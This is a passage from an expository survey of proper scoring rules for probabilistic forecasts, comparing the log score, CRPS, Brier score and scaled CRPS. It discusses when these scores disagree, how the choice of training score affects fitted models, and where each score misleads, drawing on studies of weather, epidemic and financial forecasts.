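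When all three conditions hold, the better-informed forecaster wins under every proper score. The entropy of a proper score is concave, so dividing the cases by extra information can only lower the average entropy. If any of the conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score.

The first condition is easy to overlook because two forecasters can both use their information perfectly. Patton gives an example in which they forecast a mean. One forecaster sees a weak signal that is always useful, and the other sees a strong signal of a crisis that occurs in 5% of periods. Which of them does better depends on the penalty for errors, even among penalties that all reward reporting the mean honestly.

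Patton simulated 10,000 daily stock returns with changing volatility and a long left tail, then compared two distribution forecasts. One was a normal distribution with its variance estimated from the previous 100 days, and the other was the distribution of the previous 100 returns. The normal forecast has the wrong shape, while the other can take any shape but is noisier. Patton scored them with versions of the CRPS that weight the tails differently. The normal forecast won when both tails counted equally or the right tail counted more, and lost when the left tail counted more. The simulation did not include the log score, but it shows that even closely related versions of the CRPS can rank the same forecasts differently.

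Outside simulations, at least one of Patton's conditions nearly always fails. Patton therefore recommends that whoever asks for forecasts announce in advance the one score they will use to evaluate them. Averaging results over several scores is a poor substitute, because it can hide a forecaster who is clearly the best on the score that matters to the user. Waghmare and Ziegel consider the disagreement unsurprising and see no alternative to choosing a score that suits the application.

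### When a better log score comes with a worse answer

Deshpande and colleagues looked for cases in which the log score conflicts with other aims. They use *test log-likelihood*, the average log-density on new data. This is the negative of the average log score, so higher is better.

Their first set of experiments concerns Bayesian models, which describe the uncertainty about their parameters with a *posterior distribution*. Computing this distribution exactly is often too slow, so researchers use approximations and often compare them by test log-likelihood. Deshpande and colleagues drew 100 points scattered around a line, with noise that increased along the line, and fitted a model that wrongly assumed constant noise. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. They then took a very accurate approximation and deliberately stretched it.

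The more they stretched it, the higher the test log-likelihood became. The highest-scoring approximation put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99. Because that range includes zero, a researcher who chose this approximation could not have told whether the two variables were related, although the exact posterior showed clearly that they were. The model's noise level was too low, and exaggerating the uncertainty about the line made up for this in the predictions.

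The same thing happened without deliberate stretching when they used SWAG, a standard approximation method, to fit a straight line to 500 points from a curve. They tried five learning rates, which control how far the algorithm moves at each step. The learning rate with the highest test log-likelihood gave the worst approximation. Its interval for the slope was −4.46 to 0.74, while the exact interval was −1.96 to −1.79.

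In a third experiment, some stretched approximations had a higher test log-likelihood than the exact posterior even though the model was correct. The experiment used only ten data points. With so little data, the posterior can be centred some distance from the true parameters, and a wider distribution then gives more probability to values close to them.

In these cases, the log score worked as intended. It estimates how close the predictions are to the distribution of new data, and the stretched approximations did predict new data better. Neither the log score nor the CRPS of the predictions measures how close an approximation is to the posterior.

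In their second set of experiments, Deshpande and colleagues compare test log-likelihood with the root mean squared error. In one, the data followed a wave with a little noise. A model that assumed a repeating pattern recovered the wave well, with an error of 0.355, but they had fixed its noise at a standard deviation of about 1.26, several times too high. A second model predicted an almost flat line, with an error of 0.737. It had the higher test log-likelihood because its stated uncertainty roughly matched the size of its errors.

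The other example is simpler and uses far more data, with 100,000 points to fit the models and 395,000 to test them. The outcomes lie around a straight line through zero, with Laplace noise. One model can fit this line but wrongly assumes normal noise. The other correctly assumes Laplace noise but fixes the intercept at 0.45 instead of zero. The last column of the table gives the expected CRPS of the two fitted models, calculated from their formulas.

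| Model | Average log score | Root mean squared error | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right line, wrong noise | 1.420 | 1.000 | 0.536 |
| Wrong line, right noise | 1.389 | 1.025 | 0.548 |

The model with the better log score has the worse squared error, and with this much data the difference is not due to chance.

Squared error evaluates only the mean, so this result does not show that the log score chose the worse probabilistic forecast. The first model has the lower squared error because its line is right, whatever the shape of its noise. The CRPS is a fairer comparison because it evaluates the whole distribution, as the log score does. The first model also has the better CRPS, so two strictly proper scores disagree about models fitted to 100,000 points. Each model is wrong in a different way, and the two scores penalize each kind of error by different amounts.

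A forecast can get a good log score even when its mean is far off. Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecaster moves 0.1% of the probability to around one million. The forecast mean is then about 1,000, but the expected log score gets worse by only 0.001. The expected CRPS gets worse by about 1.0, an increase nearly twice its best possible value of 0.56. Deshpande and colleagues still think test log-likelihood can be a compelling choice for judging predictions, but they ask researchers to state the purpose of an analysis and then choose a measure that fits it.

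### Forecasts that are too wide or too narrow

In the temperature example, the forecaster whose standard deviation was twice the true value had the better log score, and the one whose standard deviation was half the true value had the better CRPS. Buchweitz and colleagues proved that, when the forecast has the right shape, overstating the spread by some factor always worsens the expected CRPS more than understating it by the same factor. They proved the reverse for the log score for many common families, including the normal, Laplace, exponential and gamma distributions, but for the Cauchy distribution both errors have the same log-score divergence.

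The proof for the CRPS uses two properties of its divergence. The divergence is symmetric, so stating a spread of 3 °C when the true spread is 1.5 °C gets the same penalty as stating 1.5 °C when the truth is 3 °C. It also has the unit of the outcome, so doubling all the temperatures doubles the penalty. When the true spread is 3 °C, stating 6 °C therefore gets exactly twice the penalty of stating 1.5 °C. In general, overstating the spread by a factor of k is penalized k times as much as understating it by the same factor.

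The difference is small when the errors are small. If one normal forecast overstates the standard deviation by a factor of 1.1 and another understates it by the same factor, the CRPS divergence is 10% larger for the forecast that is too wide, while the log-score divergence is 14% larger for the one that is too narrow. When the spread is right but the mean is wrong, the CRPS penalizes forecasts that are too high and too low equally, and so does the log score if the distribution is symmetric.

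Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts. They ranked ten forecasters from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub on weekly deaths by state from April 2020 to March 2023. On average, the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. In retail sales forecasts from the M5 competition, the log score again tended to favour wide forecasts and the CRPS narrow ones.

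Neither dataset is a perfect test. Both contests collected forecasts as quantiles, which Buchweitz and colleagues had to turn into densities for the log score, and the conversion may have affected the rankings. The M5 data also cover only the 50 best of almost 900 teams, as judged by a version of the quantile loss, so the teams had already been selected using a score related to the CRPS.

Buchweitz and colleagues isolated the effect of spread more cleanly by comparing 30 climate models' distributions of summer maximum temperatures with the observed ones at 3,055 locations, after correcting any error in the mean. When they took the distributions that were too wide and made them too narrow by the same factor, the average CRPS divergence improved for all 30 models. When they took those that were too narrow and made them too wide by the same factor, the average log-score divergence improved for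 all 30.

Both scores are proper despite these asymmetries, since the true distribution still has the best expected score, but the asymmetries matter to forecasters who expect to be wrong. Suppose the standard deviation has been 3 °C in the past, but will be either 1.5 °C or 6 °C tomorrow with equal probability. A forecaster who has to state a single normal distribution does best with a standard deviation of about 4.4 °C under the log score and 3.4 °C under the CRPS. Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging, because the forecaster departs from the 3 °C that past data support. A forecaster who is free to state the honest forecast, an equal mixture of the two possible distributions, gets a better expected score under both rules than any single normal distribution would.

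## Does it matter which score a model was trained on?

Forecasters use proper scores to fit models as well as to judge them. Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that give the best average score on past data. If the score is negative log-likelihood, this is *maximum likelihood* estimation, the classical method. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that any strictly proper score, including the CRPS, can be used instead. With unlimited data and a family of distributions that contains the true one, all these methods find the true distribution. With limited data or the wrong family, they produce different forecasts.

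### The right family and the wrong one

The argument for maximum likelihood is strongest when the assumed family of distributions is correct. Under standard conditions, no other consistent method then gives more precise estimates in large samples. For normally distributed outcomes, a forecaster who minimises the CRPS instead needs about 5% more data to match the precision of maximum likelihood for the mean, and 24% more for the standard deviation. The difference is larger for the standard deviation because much of the information about it comes from outcomes far from the mean, and the CRPS is less sensitive to these than the log score is.

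Now suppose that temperatures follow a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. Its standard deviation is 3 °C, and a forecaster wrongly fits a normal distribution. Even with unlimited data, minimising the CRPS gives a standard deviation of 2.81 °C. Maximum likelihood gives 3.00 °C, because a normal distribution fitted this way always matches the true standard deviation. The table shows how many outcomes fall inside each forecast's central intervals.

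| Stated coverage | Fitted by maximum likelihood | Fitted by minimum CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

The CRPS fit describes the middle of the distribution better than the likelihood fit does, but the tails worse. No standard deviation would make all three rows correct, because the normal distribution has the wrong shape.

### Two studies of weather forecasts

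*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) proposed fitting weather forecasts by minimising the CRPS. The method turned each 48-hour forecast from the five-member Pacific Northwest ensemble described earlier, whose spread was too small, into a normal distribution. The mean was a constant plus a weighted sum of the five members. The variance was c + dS², where S² is the variance of the ensemble, so the forecast could widen when the members disagreed. The paper estimated c, d and the weights from the 40 most recent days of data, and tested the forecasts on 39 days between 24 April and 30 June 2000.

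| Forecast and fitting method | CRPS | Log score | Coverage of the 66.7% interval | Average width (mb or °C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, maximum likelihood | 1.394 | 2.327 | 68.1% | 4.92 |
| Pressure, minimum CRPS | 1.393 | 2.326 | 65.9% | 4.71 |
| Temperature, maximum likelihood | 1.615 | 2.490 | 72.7% | 5.92 |
| Temperature, minimum CRPS | 1.606 | 2.487 | 68.6% | 5.43 |

Gneiting and colleagues concluded that minimum CRPS clearly performed better and that maximum likelihood tends to make forecasts too wide. The results support this, since the CRPS fits had intervals 4% and 8% narrower, with coverage closer to the target. But the scores hardly differed. The average CRPS improved by less than 1%, in one region and one season, and the CRPS fits had slightly better log scores than the maximum likelihood fits, although maximum likelihood optimises the log score.

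Many meteorologists adopted CRPS minimization, and they often reported sharper and better-calibrated forecasts than with maximum likelihood. This was puzzling because the two methods should nearly agree when the model is right. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, suspected that assuming a normal distribution caused the difference. They used temperature forecasts for 11 sites in central Europe from 2011 to 2016, at lead times from 6 hours to four days, to fit 311 regressions, one for each available combination of site and lead time. They fitted each regression with normal, logistic and Student t distributions, using both methods.

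At an Alpine site, 24-hour-ahead forecasts that used a normal distribution were poorly calibrated whether they were fitted by likelihood or by CRPS. The histogram of F(y) for the likelihood fit had a large hump in the middle, a sign that the forecasts were too wide. The CRPS fit had a smaller hump but also peaks near 0.05 and 0.95, so its forecasts were sharper but fit the tails less well. With a Student t distribution, both histograms were almost flat and the two methods gave nearly the same forecasts.

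Across all sites and lead times, each fitting method tended to do better on the score it optimizes. Replacing the normal distribution with the Student t improved the average CRPS in 80% of the regressions fitted by minimum CRPS and 86% of those fitted by maximum likelihood. It improved the log score in 93% and 97%, respectively. At 18 hours ahead, however, the Student t's tails were too heavy, and the logistic distribution was the best calibrated.

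Gebetsberger and colleagues then simulated 5,000 forecasts with logistic outcomes and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. When they fitted normal distributions, maximum likelihood gave a larger spread than minimum CRPS, as in the temperature example above. When they fitted logistic distributions, both methods recovered the true parameters, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less between repetitions.

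They do not recommend one method over the other, but they advise treating a disagreement between the two fits as a warning that the assumed distribution is wrong. To check for this, a forecaster only needs to fit the same model twice, once with each score.

### How the log score can stop a network from learning

Neural networks have a further difficulty, which arises during training. A common design predicts both a mean μ and a variance σ² for each case and minimises the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. Apart from a constant, the loss for one outcome y is

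$$\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Training changes μ and σ² in small steps that reduce the loss, and the size of each step depends on the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

Early in training, the network predicts the mean badly for some inputs. The squared error there is larger than σ², so the gradient with respect to σ² is negative and training increases σ² until it roughly equals the squared error. The gradient with respect to the mean has σ² in its denominator, so it shrinks as the variance grows, and training then corrects the mean only slowly.

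*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) identifies this as the reason such networks often get stuck with a poor fit. Regions that the network fits badly at the start receive less and less weight, so it predicts high uncertainty even where the outcome may be predictable.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies the gradient for each case by σ²ᵝ, the variance raised to the power β. With β = 0 this is ordinary negative log-likelihood, and with β = 1 the mean is trained as it would be under squared error. The table compares the size of the gradient for the mean in two cases where the standard deviation already equals the error. It also includes the CRPS, whose gradient has size 2Φ(z) − 1, where z is the error divided by the standard deviation.

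| Training loss | Error of 10, σ = 10 | Error of 1, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.1 | 1 |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CRPS | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Squared error (β = 1) | 10 | 1 |

Negative log-likelihood gives the worse prediction a tenth of the correction it gives the better one, while the CRPS corrects both equally because its correction depends only on the ratio of the error to the standard deviation. Seitzer and colleagues suggest starting with β = 0.5 in most cases. They also think the problem largely explains why practitioners so often give up on predicting the variance and assume it is constant. β-NLL is only for training a network, and comparing the finished forecasts still requires a proper score.

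Roordink and Hess write in *Scoring rule nets* that maximum likelihood can overestimate variance "to an unacceptable degree", mostly in models that predict several quantities together. They add that models of a single quantity often minimise the CRPS instead. But a likelihood term can also prevent overconfidence. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* trains a network mainly on the squared error of samples from its forecast. On average, this loss equals the squared error of the forecast mean plus the forecast variance, which is the improper score described earlier that rewards forecasts with no uncertainty. It therefore adds a negative log-likelihood term to stop the predicted variances from collapsing to zero.

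### Does it pay to train on the judging score?

If a benchmark uses the CRPS, minimising the CRPS in training usually works for small statistical models. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin and colleagues (2020) fitted the same models by optimising each of seven scores separately, then evaluated every fit on all seven. The scores were the log score, the quantile loss at the 5% and 10% levels, and four versions of the log score that concentrate on one tail. For two of the models, a naive one and GARCH (a standard model of changing volatility), the fit that had optimised the evaluation score came first or tied for first in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and evaluation score.

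The gain from training a model on the score used to evaluate it varied greatly. Training the GARCH model on the 5% quantile loss instead of the log score cut that loss by 18%, from 0.152 to 0.125. For the naive model, the same change cut it by only 1%, from 0.161 to 0.159. On the log score for the lowest 10% of outcomes, the naive model gained more, improving by 0.068 compared with 0.017 for GARCH. You can't tell from the model or the score alone whether matching the training score to the evaluation score will be worthwhile.

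The GARCH model that did best on the 5% quantile loss had a worse overall log score (1.92) than the version trained on the log score (1.60). A quantile loss at one level evaluates only that quantile, so a model can do well on it while describing the rest of the distribution badly.

With large pretrained models, even the basic expectation can fail. Landsgesell and colleagues started from a version of TabPFN, the model for tabular data introduced earlier, and *fine-tuned* it, meaning that they continued its training, with a different score each time. They then evaluated each version on the ScoringBench datasets under a wide range of scores. Many of their training scores came from one family, the energy scores for a single quantity:

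$$\mathbb{E}|X - y|^{b} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|^{b}$$

With the exponent b = 1, this score is the CRPS. With b = 2, it is the squared error of the mean, which is not strictly proper. Lower exponents make large errors count for less. Suppose two models give single-valued forecasts. The first is always wrong by 0.1, and the second is exactly right except in one case out of 15, when it is wrong by 2. The first model has the lower (better) average CRPS, 0.10 compared with 0.13, but with b = 0.5 the second has the lower average score, 0.09 compared with 0.32.

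In tests by Landsgesell and colleagues, a model fine-tuned with a given exponent did not reliably rank first when evaluated with that exponent. The version trained with b = 0.5 was among the best at every exponent they tried. Versions trained with larger exponents didn't consistently rank first even when evaluated with their own exponent. Fine-tuning on squared error reduced the root mean squared error by only about 1% on average.

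Landsgesell and colleagues did not isolate any single cause for this result, but they suggest that the score may interact with the amount of training, the capacity of the model and settings such as the learning rate. For instance, a score with b = 0.5 might produce steadier training on data with outliers. The result is also based on ranks, which don't show how large the differences were. Landsgesell and colleagues recommend treating the training score as one more setting to tune. A team whose forecasts will be evaluated with the CRPS would then try several scores in training and keep whichever gives the best CRPS on validation data.

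### Recent models that train without likelihood

Some models can't easily use negative log-likelihood because they produce samples without a formula for their density. Machine-learning weather models are the main example. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*. A network takes the current state of the atmosphere and random noise and produces one forecast. Running it again with fresh noise gives another member of the ensemble. Training adjusts the network to reduce the CRPS of a small ensemble. Because the CRPS gives credit for spread, the members don't all become identical.

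AIFS-CRPS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, is trained on the almost fair version of the CRPS, and a 2025 model by Alet and colleagues is trained on the fair version. In *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition*, Kent and Turner (2026) call CRPS training the state of the art in probabilistic modelling, but note that it ignores how the quantities in a forecast vary together. In their experiments, the ensemble's spread often matched its errors over the period covered by training, but could become too small or too large in longer forecasts.

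Greenbury and colleagues compared CRPS training with flow matching, which learns to turn random noise step by step into a sample from the forecast distribution. They used four simulated physical systems and gave both methods the same model size and computing budget. The CRPS-trained ensembles typically had intervals with more reliable coverage, and they produced forecasts much faster. Neither method was trained to optimise coverage, so comparing them on it did not automatically favour the CRPS.

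The training score accounted for only part of the difference. The flow-matching models also worked on compressed data, which is common practice because the method is slow. When Greenbury and colleagues applied generative models of this kind to the full data, the models' coverage was comparable to that of the CRPS-trained ensembles, though they were still much slower.

Models for general time series have moved away from likelihood too. *Moirai-MoE* (2024) presents a pretrained forecasting model that minimises the negative log-likelihood of a mixture of distributions. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) presents a later model in the same family that instead minimises the quantile loss averaged over nine levels, from 10% to 90%. The paper says that weighting these levels equally encourages accurate and well-calibrated quantile forecasts. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*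 (2026) points out that this loss approximates the CRPS. The approximation leaves out the tails, below the 10% quantile and above the 90% quantile, where a fifth of outcomes should fall. Two forecasts with the same nine quantiles get the same loss, however much their tails differ.

Changing a score to suit a new kind of data can also make it improper. In survival analysis, researchers often know only that a patient was still alive when a study ended. Waghmare and Ziegel report that some teams adapted the CRPS and the Brier score to such data and used them in place of likelihood. They add that Rindt and colleagues showed in 2022 that these versions were improper. The log-likelihood adapted to the same data is proper.

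The Brier score is appealing for language models because it has an upper limit. Damani and colleagues (2025) used it to train models to state how confident they are in their answers. To see why the limit matters, suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus the score of its stated confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0 points under either score. If the model has a 50% chance of being right and says so, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points under the Brier score, which is better than answering wrong on purpose. Under the log score, the same attempt earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points, which is worse. The log score favors the deliberately wrong answer whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

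### Comparing models that trained on different scores

Suppose two teams use the same normal model for the logistic temperatures described above, but one fits it by minimum CRPS and the other by maximum likelihood. With enough data, the first team scores better on the CRPS and the second on the log score, even though neither has a better model or knows more about the weather.

Whether this is unfair depends on what the contest is for. If the CRPS reflects what users need, the first team's forecasts are better for them, and training on the judging score is good practice. Announcing the score in advance, as Patton advises, gives every team the same opportunity. If the aim is to find out which model design is better, the comparison is misleading, because an advantage that came from the training score looks like an advantage of the design.

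Both explanations are plausible for one example in the Koopman autoencoder paper, which forecasts satellite measurements of forests after estimating the system's starting state from many earlier observations. One method chose the mean of that state by minimising squared error, and the other chose both its mean and variance by minimising the CRPS. On a test area, the average CRPS was 0.0273 for the first method and 0.0244 for the second. The second method had an advantage because it was evaluated on the score it minimised. But the first method was also clearly underconfident, because it set the spread as though it had seen a single observation. At least part of the gain therefore probably reflects better calibration.

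The cleanest remedy is to train every design on every score and report all the combinations, as Martin and colleagues did. If design A beats design B under the CRPS whichever score they trained on, the training score doesn't explain its lead. When retraining is too expensive, evaluators can add a proper score that none of the models trained on, or check both the coverage and the width of the intervals. They should also state each model's training score next to its results. For example, a benchmark that averages the quantile loss over the levels from 10% to 90% uses exactly the loss that *Moirai 2.0* minimises. A rival trained by maximum likelihood has also had to fit the tails, which that benchmark doesn't measure.

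## Where does the CRPS mislead, and when is negative log-likelihood better?

Negative log-likelihood is the better score when you care about how much probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, especially if that outcome is rare. The CRPS measures how close the whole forecast distribution was to the outcome. A forecast can score well on the CRPS despite serious errors about unlikely events, and the most uncertain cases can dominate an average score. Several modified scores reduce these problems, but each has drawbacks.

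### What the log score measures

The log score depends only on the density at the outcome, a property called *locality*. A short argument shows why, as Bernardo found, essentially no other smooth proper score has this property. Suppose a score is some function s of the density at the outcome, and the true density is g. If an honest forecaster moves a tiny amount of probability ε from the value y₁ to the value y₂, the expected score changes by about

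$$\varepsilon\left[g(y_2)\,s'(g(y_2)) - g(y_1)\,s'(g(y_1))\right]$$

An honest forecast can be optimal only if this is zero for every pair of values. So u·s′(u) must be the same constant for every density value u, which means s must be a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more scores qualify if they can also depend on the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome. One of these, the Hyvärinen score, underlies a common method for training image generators.

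Du (2020) makes the fullest case for locality in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, arguing in part that differences between log scores are easy to interpret. If one forecaster's average score is lower by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, that forecaster typically gave the outcomes twice as much probability as the other did, a gain of one bit of information.

The same difference is also a rate of return. I. J. Good connected the log score with betting in 1952, and Roulston and Smith developed the idea for weather forecasts in 2002. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds from a forecast q, and a gambler with a forecast p spreads all their money over the possible outcomes in proportion to p. When y happens, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by p(y)/q(y), so its logarithm grows by the difference between the two log scores. If the chance of rain is 70% every day and the bookmaker assumes 50%,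 the log wealth of a gambler who knows the true chance grows by an average of 0.082 per day. After 100 days with 70 days of rain, the gambler has about 3,700 times the original stake.

A bookmaker with the better CRPS can lose to a gambler with the better log score. In the earlier temperature example, where the true standard deviation was 3 °C, a forecaster who stated 1.5 °C had a better expected CRPS but a worse expected log score than one who stated 6 °C. If the forecaster who stated 1.5 °C set the odds and the other placed bets, the gambler's wealth would typically grow by 63% a day.

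However, few people who use forecasts bet everything they own each day at fair odds. Du accepts that these interpretations depend on particular situations, and argues that users who can write down their own gains and losses should evaluate forecasts with those instead of a score. Du also says that the CRPS has no direct interpretation that would help with decisions. That seems too strong, because the CRPS is in the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value.

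### Good scores for outcomes the forecast ruled out

Because a forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome equals its median, it can score well on a value to which it gave almost no probability. Du illustrates this with two forecasts that have the same two-peaked shape but different centres. In a version with temperatures, forecast A puts tomorrow's temperature near either 12 or 22 °C, with equal chances and a standard deviation of 1 °C around each peak. Forecast B is the same but 5 °C warmer, with peaks at 17 and 27 °C. The reading is 17 °C.

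| | Density at 17 °C | Log score | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A (12 or 22 °C) | 0.0000015 | 13.4 | 2.22 |
| Forecast B (17 or 27 °C) | 0.20 | 1.6 | 2.62 |

B gave the outcome about 134,000 times as much density as A did, but A has the better CRPS. The 17 °C reading gives A its best possible CRPS, even though A assigned almost no probability to temperatures near 17 °C.

Du adds that the problem can also affect fitting. If the temperature were always 17 °C and a forecaster could only shift this two-peaked shape left or right, minimizing the CRPS would centre the shape on 17 °C and so give that temperature almost no probability. This is consistent with the CRPS being proper, since a forecaster free to choose any distribution would put all the probability on 17 °C and score zero.

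The usual defence of the CRPS is that closeness to the outcome matters. Waghmare and Ziegel see it as an advantage that the CRPS gives better scores to forecasts with more probability near the outcome, whereas the log score can penalise a forecast heavily however close it was overall. Du replies that A and B are a counterexample. Both arguments are partly right. Moving probability towards the outcome from one side, without crossing it, always improves the CRPS. But the CRPS also depends on how far away the rest of the probability is. A scores better than B because all of A's probability is about 5 °C from the outcome, while half of B's is about 10 °C away.

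The log score has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the probability given to the outcome. Suppose a thermometer shows whole degrees and reads 18 °C. One forecast gave 10% to 18 °C and 45% each to 17 and 19 °C. Another gave 10% to 18 °C and 90% to 30 °C. Both have a log score of 2.30, although the second would have been far worse for anyone deciding how much electricity to buy for air conditioning. Their CRPS values are 0.4 and 9.7 °C. Du cites Bernardo and Smith's distinction between problems of pure inference, which suit local scores such as the log score because only the probability of the outcome matters, and practical problems such as controlling stock, which often need other scores.

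### Wind speed or wind power?

The choice of variable can also change which forecast gets the better CRPS. The power in wind is proportional to the cube of its speed. Suppose the speed is 10 metres per second and two single-valued forecasts were 8 and 11.7. The second has the smaller error, 1.7 compared with 2. After cubing, the outcome is 1,000 and the forecasts are 512 and 1,602, so the first has the smaller error, 488 compared with 602. Du shows the same reversal with two-peaked distributions. For wind speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9, one forecast has the better CRPS for speed and the other has the better CRPS for power.

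A change of variable can reverse the CRPS's ranking of two forecasts, but it never alters the log score's ranking. Du regards the reversal as a contradiction in the CRPS, since both versions of a forecast contain the same information. But errors in the two variables have different consequences. A company that sells wind power loses money in proportion to errors in power, so it should calculate the CRPS for power. The reversal is a problem only when there is no reason to prefer one variable.

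### Rare events

Suppose each of many independent sites has a 1% chance of flooding each year. The table shows how much higher the expected score is for forecasts of 0.01% and 1.99% than for a forecast of 1%. Both forecasts are wrong by the same amount, in opposite directions.

| Forecast | Extra Brier score | Extra log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 1.99% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

The honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 and an expected log score of 0.056. Understating the risk a hundredfold therefore raises the Brier score by only 1%, but the log score by 65%. The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally, while the log score penalizes the understatement about 12 times as much as the other error.

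For many decisions, the two errors have very different consequences. If flood barriers cost 1 unit and prevent a loss of 200, they are worth building whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 0.5%. Someone who trusted the 1.99% forecast would correctly build them, but someone who trusted the 0.01% forecast would not, and would face an expected loss of 2 units instead of paying 1.

The Brier score can still detect the error, even though the difference in scores is small. With 1,000 cases, the honest forecast beats the 0.01% forecast on the log score if at least three floods happen, which has a 99.7% chance, and on the Brier score if at least six happen, which has a 93.4% chance. The error is more likely to be missed when the average also includes many ordinary events, because their much larger Brier scores can easily hide a difference of 0.0001.

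The CRPS barely penalizes a forecast for ruling out a rare event, because it adds up Brier scores over all thresholds and the Brier score has the same weakness. Suppose the correct temperature forecast has a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, which gives a 1% chance of more than 22 °C. A second forecast moves that 1% to just below 22 °C, leaving no probability for anything hotter. Its expected CRPS is worse by only about 0.00005 °C, out of a total of 1.69 °C, so a heat-health service that compared the two forecasts by their average CRPS would find them practically identical. The second forecast's negative log-likelihood, however, becomes infinite on the first day above 22 °C.

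### The most uncertain cases dominate the average

The CRPS also weights equally serious errors differently in different cases. Bolin and Wallin consider two normally distributed quantities, the first with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. Model A's forecast is exactly right for the second quantity, but its standard deviation for the first is too large by a factor of five. Model B's forecast is exactly right for the first quantity, but its standard deviation for the second is too large by a factor of two. The table shows how far each model's average expected score is above the best possible.

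| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Log score | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Model A wins under the CRPS, although its relative error is much larger. The CRPS penalizes an error of a given relative size ten times as much for the second quantity as for the first, because its penalty is proportional to the true spread. The log score gives the same penalty for both. Bolin and Wallin call a score *locally scale invariant* if small errors that are the same fraction of the true spread always get the same penalty.

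They propose a modified score with this property, the *scaled CRPS*. With lower scores better, it is

$$\text{SCRPS}(F, y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|} + \frac{1}{2}\log \mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

As in the CRPS, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's own spread, and the second penalizes spread, as in the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Using squared distances in the formula gives that score, up to a constant factor and an added constant. The scaled CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean and is as easy to calculate from an ensemble as the CRPS.

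Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 observations whose volatility changed over time, and tested how often the true model scored better than ones that overstated or understated the spread. It scored best about equally often under the log score and the scaled CRPS, but considerably less often under the CRPS. All three scores are proper, so with enough data the true model would score best under each, but the CRPS needed more data because the most volatile periods dominated its average.

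They also forecast the number of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Removing the roughly 20 segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS, so those segments had a disproportionately large effect on it. The scaled CRPS was much less sensitive to their removal.

The scaled CRPS divides by the forecast's spread, so unlike the CRPS, it can't score a single-valued forecast or an ensemble whose members are all equal. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant inside the logarithm of the general formula behind the score, but someone then has to choose the constant.

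Scale dependence is sometimes desirable, as in the earlier example of epidemic deaths. Bolin and Wallin make a similar point about forecasts of disease cases by county. A locally scale-invariant score removes the weighting by population, which gives each person in a small county more influence on the result.

### Dividing by a reference, or taking logarithms

Skill scores are also meant to put easy and hard cases on the same scale, by dividing a forecaster's score by that of a reference forecast. As the earlier rain example showed, this can make a score improper, because the divisor depends on the outcome. Dividing by a number fixed before the outcome is known avoids this problem. For example, an evaluator could divide each city's CRPS by the historical spread of temperatures there. The score stays proper because neither the forecast nor the outcome can change the divisor. But the evaluator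 needs a good estimate of how predictable each case is, and historical spread is a poor guide to whether tomorrow is unusually uncertain.

For positive quantities, you can also calculate the CRPS for the logarithm of the outcome. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur and forecasting 2 when 4 occur then both have an error of 0.69, so the score measures relative errors. It is still strictly proper as long as the logarithm has a finite mean. Zero has no logarithm, so people often add 1 to every count first. Forecasting 0 deaths when 1 occurs then gets the same penalty as forecasting 200 when 401 occur, which few users would want. Adding a different constant changes the relative weight of small counts and can change how forecasts rank.

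### The forecaster's dilemma

If extreme events matter most, it seems natural to evaluate forecasts only on the occasions when one happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that this can discredit the best forecaster. They point to the public attention that economists received for having predicted the 2008 financial crisis, and to the Italian scientists whom a court convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake. (The country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.)

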